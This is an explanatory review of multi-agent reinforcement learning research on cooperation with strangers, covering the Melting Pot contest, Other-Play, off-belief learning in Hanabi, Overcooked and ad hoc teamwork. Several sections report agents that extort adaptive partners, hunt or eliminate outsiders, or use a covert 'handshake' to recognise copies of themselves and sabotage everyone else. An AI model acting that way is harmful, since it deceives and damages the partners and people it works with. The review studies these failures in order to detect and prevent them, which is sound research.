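*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open contest held in 2023, based on Melting Pot, with more than 600 participants. Each team submitted agents for four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the river game, the berry game and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players earn points from walls they have claimed and can eliminate one another permanently. Teams could practise on 22 published tests, and the organizers then ranked them by the focal agents' average points on 51 hidden tests. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier result.

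The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry, which used rules its developers wrote for each game instead of machine learning. At the start of Territory: Rooms, the agents turned and fired a harmless claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they treated it as a stranger, and they hunted strangers that came within reach. In the river game, the agents lined up along the western wall, and at step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners. These two switched to eating when they had seen no dirt for a while, or when enough other players were in the water. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents preferred to collect defection tokens.

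Some of the best teams did use team reward. One trained its agents on the sum of their individual rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it wanted them to cooperate with one another and either cooperate only weakly with strangers or defect against them, but it found the two groups hard to tell apart. Another team trained its agents for the river game on the average of everyone's points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it had the same goal and the same difficulty, so it settled for agents that cooperated with everybody, which generally scored better than agents that defected against everybody.

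The high-scoring entries often treated the bots badly. In one recording, two focal agents kill the only stranger on the map and then share its territory. Trivedi and colleagues report that the problem was worse in hand-written policies than in learned ones. The top two teams ranked highest because they excelled in a few games, and the overall winner was among the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma.

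People wrote the most aggressive policies by hand, so these results don't show that team reward makes learning agents hostile. But the contest's score was itself a kind of team reward, since it counted only the focal group's points, and several developers responded by looking for ways to recognize their own side. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should rank entries game by game and use several measures of social welfare, including the effect on the background population.

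Many of the same organizers next ran a contest for language-model agents, in 2024, using Concordia, a simulator in which agents interact in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some agents did well in particular situations but few did so across different ones. Those that generalized better tended to be persuasive, adaptable and attentive to norms. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) continues the older line of work with social dilemmas in environments that also change.

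The Melting Pot scores are outdated as measures of what AI can do, because the agents of 2021 were small networks that learned each game from its pixels, with no prior knowledge of people or language. The comparison between rewards is still useful, because Leibo and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the algorithm and the game the same.

### Mixed preferences and uncertain partners

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the cooperation and make it less fragile. Most of them make the training partners less alike.

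McKee and colleagues did this by giving agents different social value orientations, a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express an orientation as an angle. If an agent earns 6 points and the others average 2, the angle of that outcome is arctan(2/6), or about 18°. An agent with a target of 45°, which means equal shares, then loses reward in proportion to the 27° gap:

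reward = own points − w · |target angle − actual angle|,

where w sets how much the division matters. A target of 0° is selfish and 90° is fully altruistic.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them for each game. Some populations were uniform, and in others the targets varied around an average. In the river game, mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned 1,939 points in total, but those with an average of 45° earned about 6, so variety alone was not enough. Results also varied widely between the 75° populations, with a standard deviation of 561 points. In uniform populations of altruists, most of the rewards went to a small part of the population. Each group was drawn from a single population, so these totals don't show how the agents would deal with outsiders.

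Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did test for that. They used a simpler formula,

reward = cos θ · own points + sin θ · others' average points,

so that an agent at 45° gives equal weight to both. Some of their agents had a slightly competitive orientation of −15°, which subtracts about 0.26 for every point the others gain on average. After training this varied group, they froze it and trained a new, purely selfish agent to do as well as possible against its members. The new agent then faced the unfamiliar bots of Melting Pot. In the two-player games, these included constant cooperators, constant defectors, players that return whatever they receive, and players that cooperate three times and then defect for good.

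In some tests of the stag hunt and games like Chicken, this training helped the agent deal with strangers, and the agent learned to adjust to its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent settled on one policy for everybody and generalized poorly. The payoffs probably explain the difference. In the stag hunt, hunting stag with a stag hunter scores 4 points instead of 2, and hunting hare with a hare hunter scores 2 instead of 0, so an agent gains by watching its partner. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores more against any partner, so watching the partner helps only if the partner's later moves depend on the agent's own. The partners in this game therefore need to be varied and include some that reciprocate.

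Baker randomized how much agents shared one another's rewards and left the agents uncertain about the amount. An agent therefore could not assume that its partner was a teammate and had to judge by what the partner did. Under these conditions, the agents learned to reciprocate and to form teams.

A short calculation shows why uncertainty about partners favours reciprocity. Suppose half of an agent's partners play tit-for-tat and the other half always defect. Over ten rounds, with the payoffs used earlier, an agent that always cooperates averages 15 points and one that always defects averages 12. An agent that plays tit-for-tat averages 19.5, because it cooperates throughout with tit-for-tat partners and defectors exploit it only in the first round. Baker's finding that agents also learn to form teams is less reassuring for outsiders, since these agents may also learn to leave others out.

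*RPM* (2022) describes a method that saves policies from earlier in training and reuses them later, so that agents experience a wider range of behaviour. Its developers trained agents on Melting Pot games for 200 million frames, with three separate runs, and compared them with standard multi-agent algorithms. The method needs no hand-made strangers, but earlier versions of an agent learned from the same reward and may differ from it mainly in skill. A population that has always trained on team reward might never produce an agent that persistently raids others.

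### Working out who the partner is

The most recent of these methods leaves the agent to identify its partner during the game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google trained agents in February 2026 on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. There was no team reward, so each agent pursued only its own points. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple random strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

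The agents did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the moves so far and adapt within the game, without changing their network's weights. With this mixed training, they learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms the researchers tried, over ten runs.

Two further experiments show that the uncertainty was essential to cooperation. The agents ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues told them who their partner was, and also when they trained only against another learner, without the random strategies. In both cases, the agents had less need to adapt during a game, and a partner can't influence an agent that doesn't adapt.

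The same adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion. An extortionist gives its partner more for cooperating than for defecting, but keeps the larger share. Suppose it cooperates in two of every three rounds as long as its partner always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the partner gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points every three rounds if it always cooperates and only 3 if it always defects. So the partner cooperates, and the extortionist gets 3 + 3 + 5 = 11.

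Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its partners and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. The researchers then trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became more cooperative over time. The researchers believe this mutual pressure also produces cooperation in the mixed training.

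This approach has a clear advantage over team reward because the agents learn to cooperate without learning to trust everybody. But cooperation emerged between agents that were both still learning. A finished product that adapts to its users but no longer trains is closer to the frozen agent, and a stranger with enough time to practise against it might learn to extort it. In the example above, the partner could make extortion unprofitable by refusing the terms. It would then lose 3 points every three rounds, and the extortionist would lose 8. An agent that always chooses its best reply will accept the terms, so developers would have to train it to reject unfair terms even when accepting them earns more.

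## Why do agents that play well together fail with partners trained separately?

In a social dilemma, a stranger can gain at the agent's expense. But agents also fail with strangers who want the same result, because each has learned a different way to reach it. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner at the first meeting, without joint training.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that reduces the problem to a single choice. Two players each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

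A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, and chance decides which. If one pair settles on lever 3 and another on lever 7, each pair earns 1 point per game, but a player from the first pair earns nothing with a player from the second. If all nine levers are equally likely, two separately trained players match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Two players who both pick the tenth lever always get 0.9. With a stranger who reasons the same way, the tenth lever would be the better choice even if it were worth only 0.12.

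Hu and colleagues ran this game from 30 random starting points. Agents trained by self-play earned the full point with their own partners, which was the most their training rewarded, but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. The tenth lever is the worst of the ten for a pair that can agree in advance, so training on a team reward leads agents away from the one choice that would work with a stranger, and longer training would not change this.

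People might solve the problem by picking the first lever in the row, an obvious choice that game theorists call a focal point. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the levers have no labels, so the players can use only the structure of the game.

### Hanabi

Most research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card, up to 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one for each discard. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero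 if it loses all three.

Players can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to tell each other the colour and number of every card they need to play. Good teams therefore put extra meaning into their hints. Some of these meanings are easy to guess. If a player points out a single red card, it probably means the partner should play it. Other meanings are arbitrary. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to show that its partner could discard the fourth card, and another that used different colours to show which card to play.

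In one Hanabi experiment, eleven agents played 1,000 games in each pairing. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other partner. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports the results as 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 in mixed pairs. Hu and colleagues later found a similar drop among stronger agents. Twelve agents trained with a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another.

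Separate training doesn't always have such a large effect. One of the two learning methods that Bard and colleagues tested produced nearly the same strategy in every run, perhaps because its agents could remember only the last action and so had few signals to choose from. The twelve SAD agents also differed in the design of their networks. Hu and colleagues chose one self-play agent from earlier work for its good cross-play, and it still scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

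### How a private signal arises

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, explain how a team reward can turn a chance habit into a convention. Suppose agent B's oldest card is playable 30% of the time. Early in training, agent A acts almost at random, but it happens to give a blue hint in 60% of the cases where that card is playable and in 40% of the others. After a blue hint, the chance that the card is playable is

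(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%.

B does slightly better by playing its oldest card more often after a blue hint. Each time this works, both agents receive the reward, which strengthens both A's habit and B's response. If A learns to give the hint in 90% of the cases where that card is playable and 10% of the others, the chance that the card is playable after a blue hint rises to 79%. For these two agents, "blue" now means "play your oldest card", even if that card is red.

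In another training run, the same hint might mean "discard your newest card". If A meets agent C from that run, A gives a blue hint to get a card played, and C throws away its newest card, which may be the only 5 of its colour. When C gives a blue hint, A plays its oldest card and has a 70% chance of losing a life. Losing three lives ends the game with no points, so mixed pairs can score close to zero even though both agents play well with their training partners. Hu and colleagues observed a real case in which one agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

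More goodwill on either side would not solve this, because each agent is already trying to help in the only way it knows.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, makes such arbitrary choices useless during training. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and scores unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. For each training game, the algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling, so the cards that A sees as blue may look green to B. The agents then play and learn from the shared score as usual.

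Self-play maximizes the expected score J(π₁, π₂) over pairs of policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play instead maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random.

Relabelling makes the private blue signal useless. When A gives a blue hint, B is equally likely to see any of the five colours, so B learns nothing from the particular colour. The hint still conveys its literal content, because the cards and the stacks change colour along with it. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now gets 1 point only one time in nine, while the tenth lever gives 0.9 points every time. The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment learned to pull the tenth lever, and they coordinated just as well with agents from other runs.

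In Hanabi, Other-Play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. Some of the agents tested were also trained to predict whether each card was playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so symmetry is only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards. Other-Play also can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One of their agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

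Other-Play requires the developer to know the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. It also requires the partner's developer to have used Other-Play or something similar. Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best method to use with a partner that uses it too. In the lever game, however, an Other-Play agent earns 0 with a partner trained by ordinary self-play, because that partner always pulls one of the nine levers the Other-Play agent avoids. An agent choosing at random among the nine would average 0.11.

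This second requirement is especially doubtful for human partners. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that even when symmetry singles out one option, people often don't settle on it, because their habits come from personal context and earlier interactions.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning restricts what an agent may conclude from its partner's actions, whereas Other-Play works on the labels in a game. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small reward, which is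 1 point if Alice does it.

Self-play agents learn to signal with the light and earn 10 points. But about half of the runs settle on "on means dog" and the rest on the reverse, so players from separate runs score +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. They average around zero, which is worse than quitting at the start. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any sensible partner, because the partner can then see the pet and the two don't have to agree on what a signal means. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier in every pairing.

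The method reaches this result by training agents on invented situations. In the Hanabi example, B has just received a blue hint and decides to play its oldest card. The algorithm then replaces B's real hand with a new one that fits everything the hints literally revealed, but draws it as though all earlier moves had been random. It applies B's action to the new hand, lets the partner respond with its current policy, and rewards B for the outcome.

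A random player would give a blue hint about equally often whether or not B's oldest card was playable. The card is therefore playable in only about 30% of the new hands, however reliable A's private signal is. If B plays it, B loses a life in the other 70%, so B doesn't learn to obey the signal and A gains nothing by sending it. But if the hints have shown that the card is a red 3 and the red stack needs a 3, the card is playable in every new hand, so what the hints literally reveal is still useful to B.

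This procedure treats only past actions as random, and the agent still expects future partners to act sensibly, so giving them a useful fact remains worthwhile. Training with a random partner would not have the same effect. In the guessing game, an agent trained that way quit, because a partner who guesses at random can't use the open view.

Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given starting policy, so separate runs should all reach the same one. They also apply the method repeatedly. Level 1 draws new hands as though the past moves were random, level 2 draws them as though a level 1 agent had made those moves, and each later level uses the agent from the level before. A level 2 agent can therefore assume that hints usually point out something useful, and agents at each later level can read slightly more into an action.

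The next table shows the Hanabi results, along with scores for two unfamiliar bots. Rank Bot mostly uses number hints to tell its partner to play a card, and Color Bot uses colour hints.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
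| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 earned nearly 21 points without any conventions, so conventions add only about 3 points for a team that shares them. The SAD agents lost more than 20 points when their partners didn't share theirs. Other-Play earned only 4.05 points with Color Bot. Its relabelling can't stop agents from settling on number hints, because colours are interchangeable with one another but not with numbers. Its high score with Rank Bot is less impressive because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent.

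Higher levels bring conventions back, but in a way that separate runs can reproduce. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure these conventions by comparing the exact chance that a card will fail, given the hints and the visible cards, with how often such cards really fail. Level 1 agents failed 1.6 percentage points less often than the calculated chance. At level 5 the difference was 21.7 points, and it was larger in games between experienced people. A convention that all off-belief agents share can still mislead another kind of partner, which may be why the score with Rank Bot fell between levels 2 and 4.

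Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can continue the game from an invented situation. It also assumes that players take turns and see each other's actions. In a game with a single simultaneous move, such as the lever game, the method is the same as self-play and could settle on any of the nine levers. Developers can put simultaneous moves into an artificial order, but the order they choose may change the result. The guarantee that separate runs agree also failed in practice in the guessing game, where higher-level agents began to differ between runs because some situations came up too rarely for them to learn reliably.

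Neither method has done as well in every game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier results for Yokai, another cooperative card game. When players had perfect memory, Other-Play scored 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play, while level 4 off-belief agents scored 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 in cross-play. When players had imperfect memory, Other-Play scored zero even in self-play.

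### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

An agent can also score low in cross-play simply because its partner creates a situation it has never seen, even though no signal is ambiguous. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a modified guessing game. Alice now presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs. Bob can always tell the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he needs no agreement with Alice. Self-play agents still failed with strangers because they had learned only about the bulbs that their own partner used. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random did perfectly with everyone.

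Gessler and colleagues suspected the same problem in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup for a shared reward. They had ten agents play one another and saved every tenth position from the games. Each agent then continued training with copies of itself, starting from these positions, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. Different agents never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores in four kitchens.

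| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | With saved positions: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Most of the cross-play loss in Overcooked therefore came from lack of experience, although gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in the last two kitchens. This result weakens earlier claims about coordination that relied on Overcooked alone, because an agent that freezes when its partner leaves a plate in an unusual place may lack experience and have learned no convention.

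OvercookedV2, the researchers' replacement, makes communication necessary. Each cook sees only a small area, and one can't see the display that shows which recipe to make. In one type of kitchen, the informed cook can give up some reward to press a button that reveals the recipe, much like removing the barrier. A second type has no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. In a third, the other cook's only clue is which ingredients the informed cook puts in the pot. The table shows self-play scores, then cross-play scores, for the simpler version of each type.

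| How the other cook can learn the recipe | Ordinary self-play | With saved positions | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button reveals it | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 |
| Feedback after each delivery | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 |
| The partner's choice of ingredients | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 |

Experience with more positions no longer closes the gap, except partly in the third type. Self-play agents had learned signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner they hadn't trained with, they either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish, which can push a score below zero.

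Other-Play mostly avoided the worst results but achieved little. No single list of symmetries fits all the kitchens, so Gessler and colleagues had to choose one, and they chose to shuffle the recipe ingredients. The deeper problem in the kitchens with feedback is that no fixed way of reading signals works with every partner. Suppose there are two recipes and two signals. The uninformed cook can only guess what the first signal means, so its first dish will be wrong in half of all games. If the delivery fails, it should swap the two meanings and keep them that way. This would limit it to one wrong dish, but the agent has to change its behaviour during the game.

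Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in kitchens with the button and badly in those with only feedback, but they did not test it. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms. But by November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had achieved far higher cross-play scores in these kitchens with general-purpose coding agents, which write their policies as programs.

### Agents that learn to spoil the game

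The agents in all of these cases are trying to help, but others have learned to recognize when a partner is not their own and lose on purpose. Researchers produced agents that do this by accident while trying to build varied partners for testing and training. A simple way to get an agent with new conventions is to reward it for scoring well with itself and badly with an existing agent, in the hope that different playing styles will make the two incompatible.

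Cui and colleagues trained Hanabi agents to score well with themselves and badly with a chosen partner, such as Rank Bot. The agents played three quarters of their games with themselves for the normal reward and the rest with the chosen partner for the reversed reward. They still scored about 24 points with themselves and almost exactly 0 with the chosen partner. However, they got the low scores by wasting lives. In an average game with the chosen partner, each type of agent played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. Ordinary off-belief agents playing with themselves played about 0.06 such cards per game.

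The agents also did it with partners they had never met, on average 1.6 times per game. This suggests they had learned to recognize themselves and treated everyone else as the target. Two agents trained against other targets were exceptions, and still scored about 10 points with Rank Bot.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe what they call a handshake, a way for an agent to tell whether its partner in Overcooked is a copy of itself. The agent begins by putting a plate in a strange place. A copy will pick the plate up, but a stranger will probably ignore it. If the plate stays where it is, the agent sabotages the game. The handshake barely hurts the agent's own team's performance and can be over within two moves. The winning entry in the 2023 Melting Pot contest identified strangers in much the same way.

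Both groups found ways to stop the agent from inferring its reward from its partner's identity. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds games that begin with a random mixture of the agent's own moves and a stranger's, then switch without warning to ordinary self-play with the normal reward. After a failed handshake, the agent can no longer tell whether it will be rewarded for losing, so it does best to keep playing properly.

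Mixed play was tested in a small game in which two players on a line score by landing on the same spot, and stepping off the end brings a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player stepped off in 16% of games between agents trained separately. With a moderate amount, this never happened, and the agent had a perfect score with itself. With too much, the agent copied the existing agent's moves exactly in 24% of games, so the method no longer produced the variety it was meant to create.

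Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, adapts off-belief learning. At each step, it randomly selects either the target or the agent itself as the agent's partner, and generates a hidden hand that fits that choice. The table compares two agents they trained to be incompatible with Rank Bot.

| Partner | Simple reversed reward | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 23.70 | 24.33 |
| Rank Bot (the target) | 0.00 | 2.21 |
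| Color Bot | 1.09 | 19.84 |
| Off-belief agent | 0.52 | 20.57 |

The ADVERSITY agent cooperates well with partners that share its approach, but it plays badly with Rank Bot because it uses colours where Rank Bot uses numbers. Sabotage fell to at most 0.1 cards per game.

These remedies may not remove every form of sabotage. Suppose an agent can choose between a strategy that earns 10 points with itself and 8 with the target, and one that earns 9 with itself and 0 with the target. If its training reward is the first score minus the second, it receives 2 for the better strategy and 9 for the worse one, so it will choose the worse one. It doesn't need to recognize its partner to do this. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that both remedies fail in a game of this kind. The paper's method allows an agent to score lower with others only where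 this raises its score with its own partner.

In all these experiments, the researchers rewarded the agents for other partners' failures. Suppose an agent plays three quarters of its games with itself and the rest with the target. If it scores 24 with itself and 20 with the target, it receives 0.75 × 24 − 0.25 × 20 = 13. If it sabotages every game with the target, it receives 18. Under a plain team reward, an agent that meets only teammates gains nothing by learning to sabotage strangers, and if strangers joined its team in training, sabotage would lower its reward. The experiments show that agents can learn to recognize and reject outsiders, but they give no reason to expect this from team reward alone.

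A high team score doesn't rule out sabotage, though. Sarkar and colleagues point out that an agent can have both the handshake and the sabotage and still score almost as well with its own partner, because good self-play doesn't determine what it should do in situations it never reaches. To find out, a developer would have to pair the agent with partners it didn't train with and then examine its moves, since Cui and colleagues' saboteur and an honest agent with unfamiliar conventions can both score close to zero.

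## Can training produce an agent that works with teammates it has never met?

It can, at least when the teammates want the same result. The methods described so far are mostly designed to make separately trained agents play alike, which helps little when a partner's developer used a different method. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork instead study how a newcomer should adapt to unfamiliar teammates as they are.

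### Guessing the partner's type

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged other researchers to build an agent that can work well with unknown teammates on a task to which all of them can contribute. Their example is a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country. Several bystanders rush to help, but they don't know who has a phone or who has learned first aid, and they may not share a language. Their goals are "perfectly aligned", so the difficulty is dividing the work.

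The newcomer can't redesign its teammates, which may be old machines that are hard to reprogram. To compare two newcomers, Stone and colleagues propose taking a team that already does its task well, removing a random member, and filling the spot with each newcomer in turn. The better newcomer is the one whose teams score higher over many trials.

Some researchers expect the solution to be an agent with one way of behaving for each class of teammate and a method for working out which class is present. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes the common version, type inference. The agent has a list of partner types and uses past interactions to estimate how probable each one is. It can then choose the action with the highest expected reward.

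Suppose warehouse robot A meets a robot it has never met before in an aisle. A's list has two types, robots that keep left and robots that keep right, and A considers them equally likely. Each type uses the opposite side from its usual one 10% of the time. If both robots keep left or both keep right, they pass each other and the team earns 2 points. Otherwise they collide and the team loses 4. A can also stop and let the other robot through, which earns the team 1 point.

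At the first meeting, moving is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so A stops and watches. The stranger keeps left. The probability that it is a left-keeper rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

Allowing for mistakes, the stranger has an 82% chance of keeping left next time. Keeping left is now worth 0.92 points to A, still slightly less than stopping. If the stranger keeps left again, A becomes 98.8% sure of the stranger's type. Keeping left is then worth 1.34 points, so A keeps left instead of stopping.

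This works quickly because the stranger matches a type on the list. If the stranger instead alternated between left and right, A's estimate would move back and forth between 50% and 90%, and A would stop at every meeting, even though the stranger was perfectly predictable. Much of the later research is about improving the list or doing without one.

Partners may also learn from what the newcomer does. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a "teacher" can pull any of three levers, while a "learner" can pull only the two worse ones and always picks the one with the better average so far. Suppose the levers yield 10, 8 and 5 points on average, and an unlucky first result of 4 has led the learner to avoid the second lever. If the teacher gives up 2 points to pull that lever once and gets the usual 8, the lever's average rises to 6. The learner then switches to it, without needing to know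 that it has a teammate, and gains about 3 points on its next pull.

### Robots in pick-up soccer

Stone and colleagues suggested pick-up games at RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, and the organizers began holding them in 2013. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) covers 38 games with 56 entries from 30 organizations. The robots were all the same humanoid model and played five against five. In 2014 and 2015, all ten robots in a game were meant to come from different groups. The groups learned the line-ups between half an hour and a few hours before the game.

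Playing well with one's own team only weakly predicted playing well with unfamiliar teammates. The correlation between a group's rank in the main competition and its rank in the drop-in games was 0.73 among the six groups that entered in 2013, but only 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015, when far more took part. The 2015 champion of the main competition came ninth in the drop-in games.

The five best drop-in players also formed a team to play the champion of the main competition. They lost 4–2 in 2014, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, with several robots going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the developers may have focused so much on guarding against poor teammates that their robots couldn't adapt to good ones.

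Robots could send one another their positions and intentions, but many misjudged where they were, so their messages could be wrong. In 2015, seven of the 19 groups that described their use of messages ignored everything they received. B-Human, a German entry, compared each teammate's reports of the ball with its own observations and trusted the teammate once several reports had matched. It finished first in 2014 and second in 2015.

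Scoring the games was difficult too. In the first two years, even a robot that never entered the field received its team's goal difference. Team rewards create the same credit problem in training. Human judges therefore also scored each robot's teamwork, but not very consistently.

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to separate teamwork from skill. They ran games between teams that were each made up of copies of a single program, and used the results to predict how each program would do on mixed teams. They measured teamwork as the difference between the actual and predicted results.

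They tested it on ten simulated players, two at each of five walking speeds. In each pair, one player left the ball to any teammate who was closer, and the other did so only for copies of itself and got in the way of everyone else. The table shows average goal differences for three of the ten.

| Player | Predicted from skill | In mixed games | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest, considerate to all | +0.183 | +0.204 | +0.021 |
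| Fastest, obstructs strangers | +0.183 | +0.109 | −0.074 |
| Slower (70% speed), considerate to all | −0.118 | +0.017 | +0.135 |

A ranking by goals would have put the fast obstructive player above the slower considerate one. The new measure ranked all five considerate players above all five obstructive ones, although MacAlpine and Stone had to correct it when skill levels varied more widely. Like the saboteurs in Hanabi, the obstructive players would have looked normal in self-play.

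People programmed these players, so the games don't test the effects of training on team rewards. But they show that players can play tolerably with teammates they have never met, and that this ability is partly separate from skill at the game itself.

### Several newcomers at once

A company may send several robots into a shared workplace. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) show why copying an agent that works well as the only newcomer isn't enough. In their example, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. The unfamiliar teammates each choose 1 a third of the time.

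In this three-player game, the team wins when exactly one player chooses 1, and each stranger independently chooses 1 with probability 1/3. A newcomer playing with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whether it chooses 0 or 1. Training with two strangers therefore can't favour either choice, and the agent might learn always to choose 1. Two copies of that agent playing with one stranger would lose every game. Even the best rule that two identical copies can follow independently wins only 4/9 of the time. But if one newcomer always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. The newcomers can benefit from this agreement even if the stranger doesn't know about it.

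Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, replaces the list of types with a neural network that learns to predict what the other agents see and do. The network condenses their behaviour so far into a set of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its actions. All the agents share one reward. In training, the newcomers joined members of five teams that other algorithms had produced.

POAM was tested on a pursuit game and four StarCraft battles, and it finished with higher scores than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. With teammates from new training runs, both POAM and a version without the prediction network scored lower, but POAM kept a clear advantage on three tasks. This was a fairly mild test, because the new teammates came from the same five algorithms.

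It also isn't clear how much modelling teammates helps in general. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared ad hoc teamwork methods given equal computing power. It found that no method was consistently best and that modelling teammates helped mainly when the task had distinct roles.

### Changing the partner or changing the kitchen

The most common way to prepare an agent for strangers is to vary its training partners. Fictitious Co-Play, for instance, trains an agent with a collection of self-play partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of them. The agent learns to adapt to different partners, but usually within a single environment.

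In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept the partner the same and varied the environment. Their example is a small game in which two agents must move onto different green squares. As in the lever game, pairs trained separately by ordinary self-play may settle on opposite conventions. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it may fail to coordinate if the squares move. Jha and colleagues trained their agents by self-play with the squares and starting points in new places each time. These agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on an arrangement kept out of training, where perfect adaptation would score 0.955.

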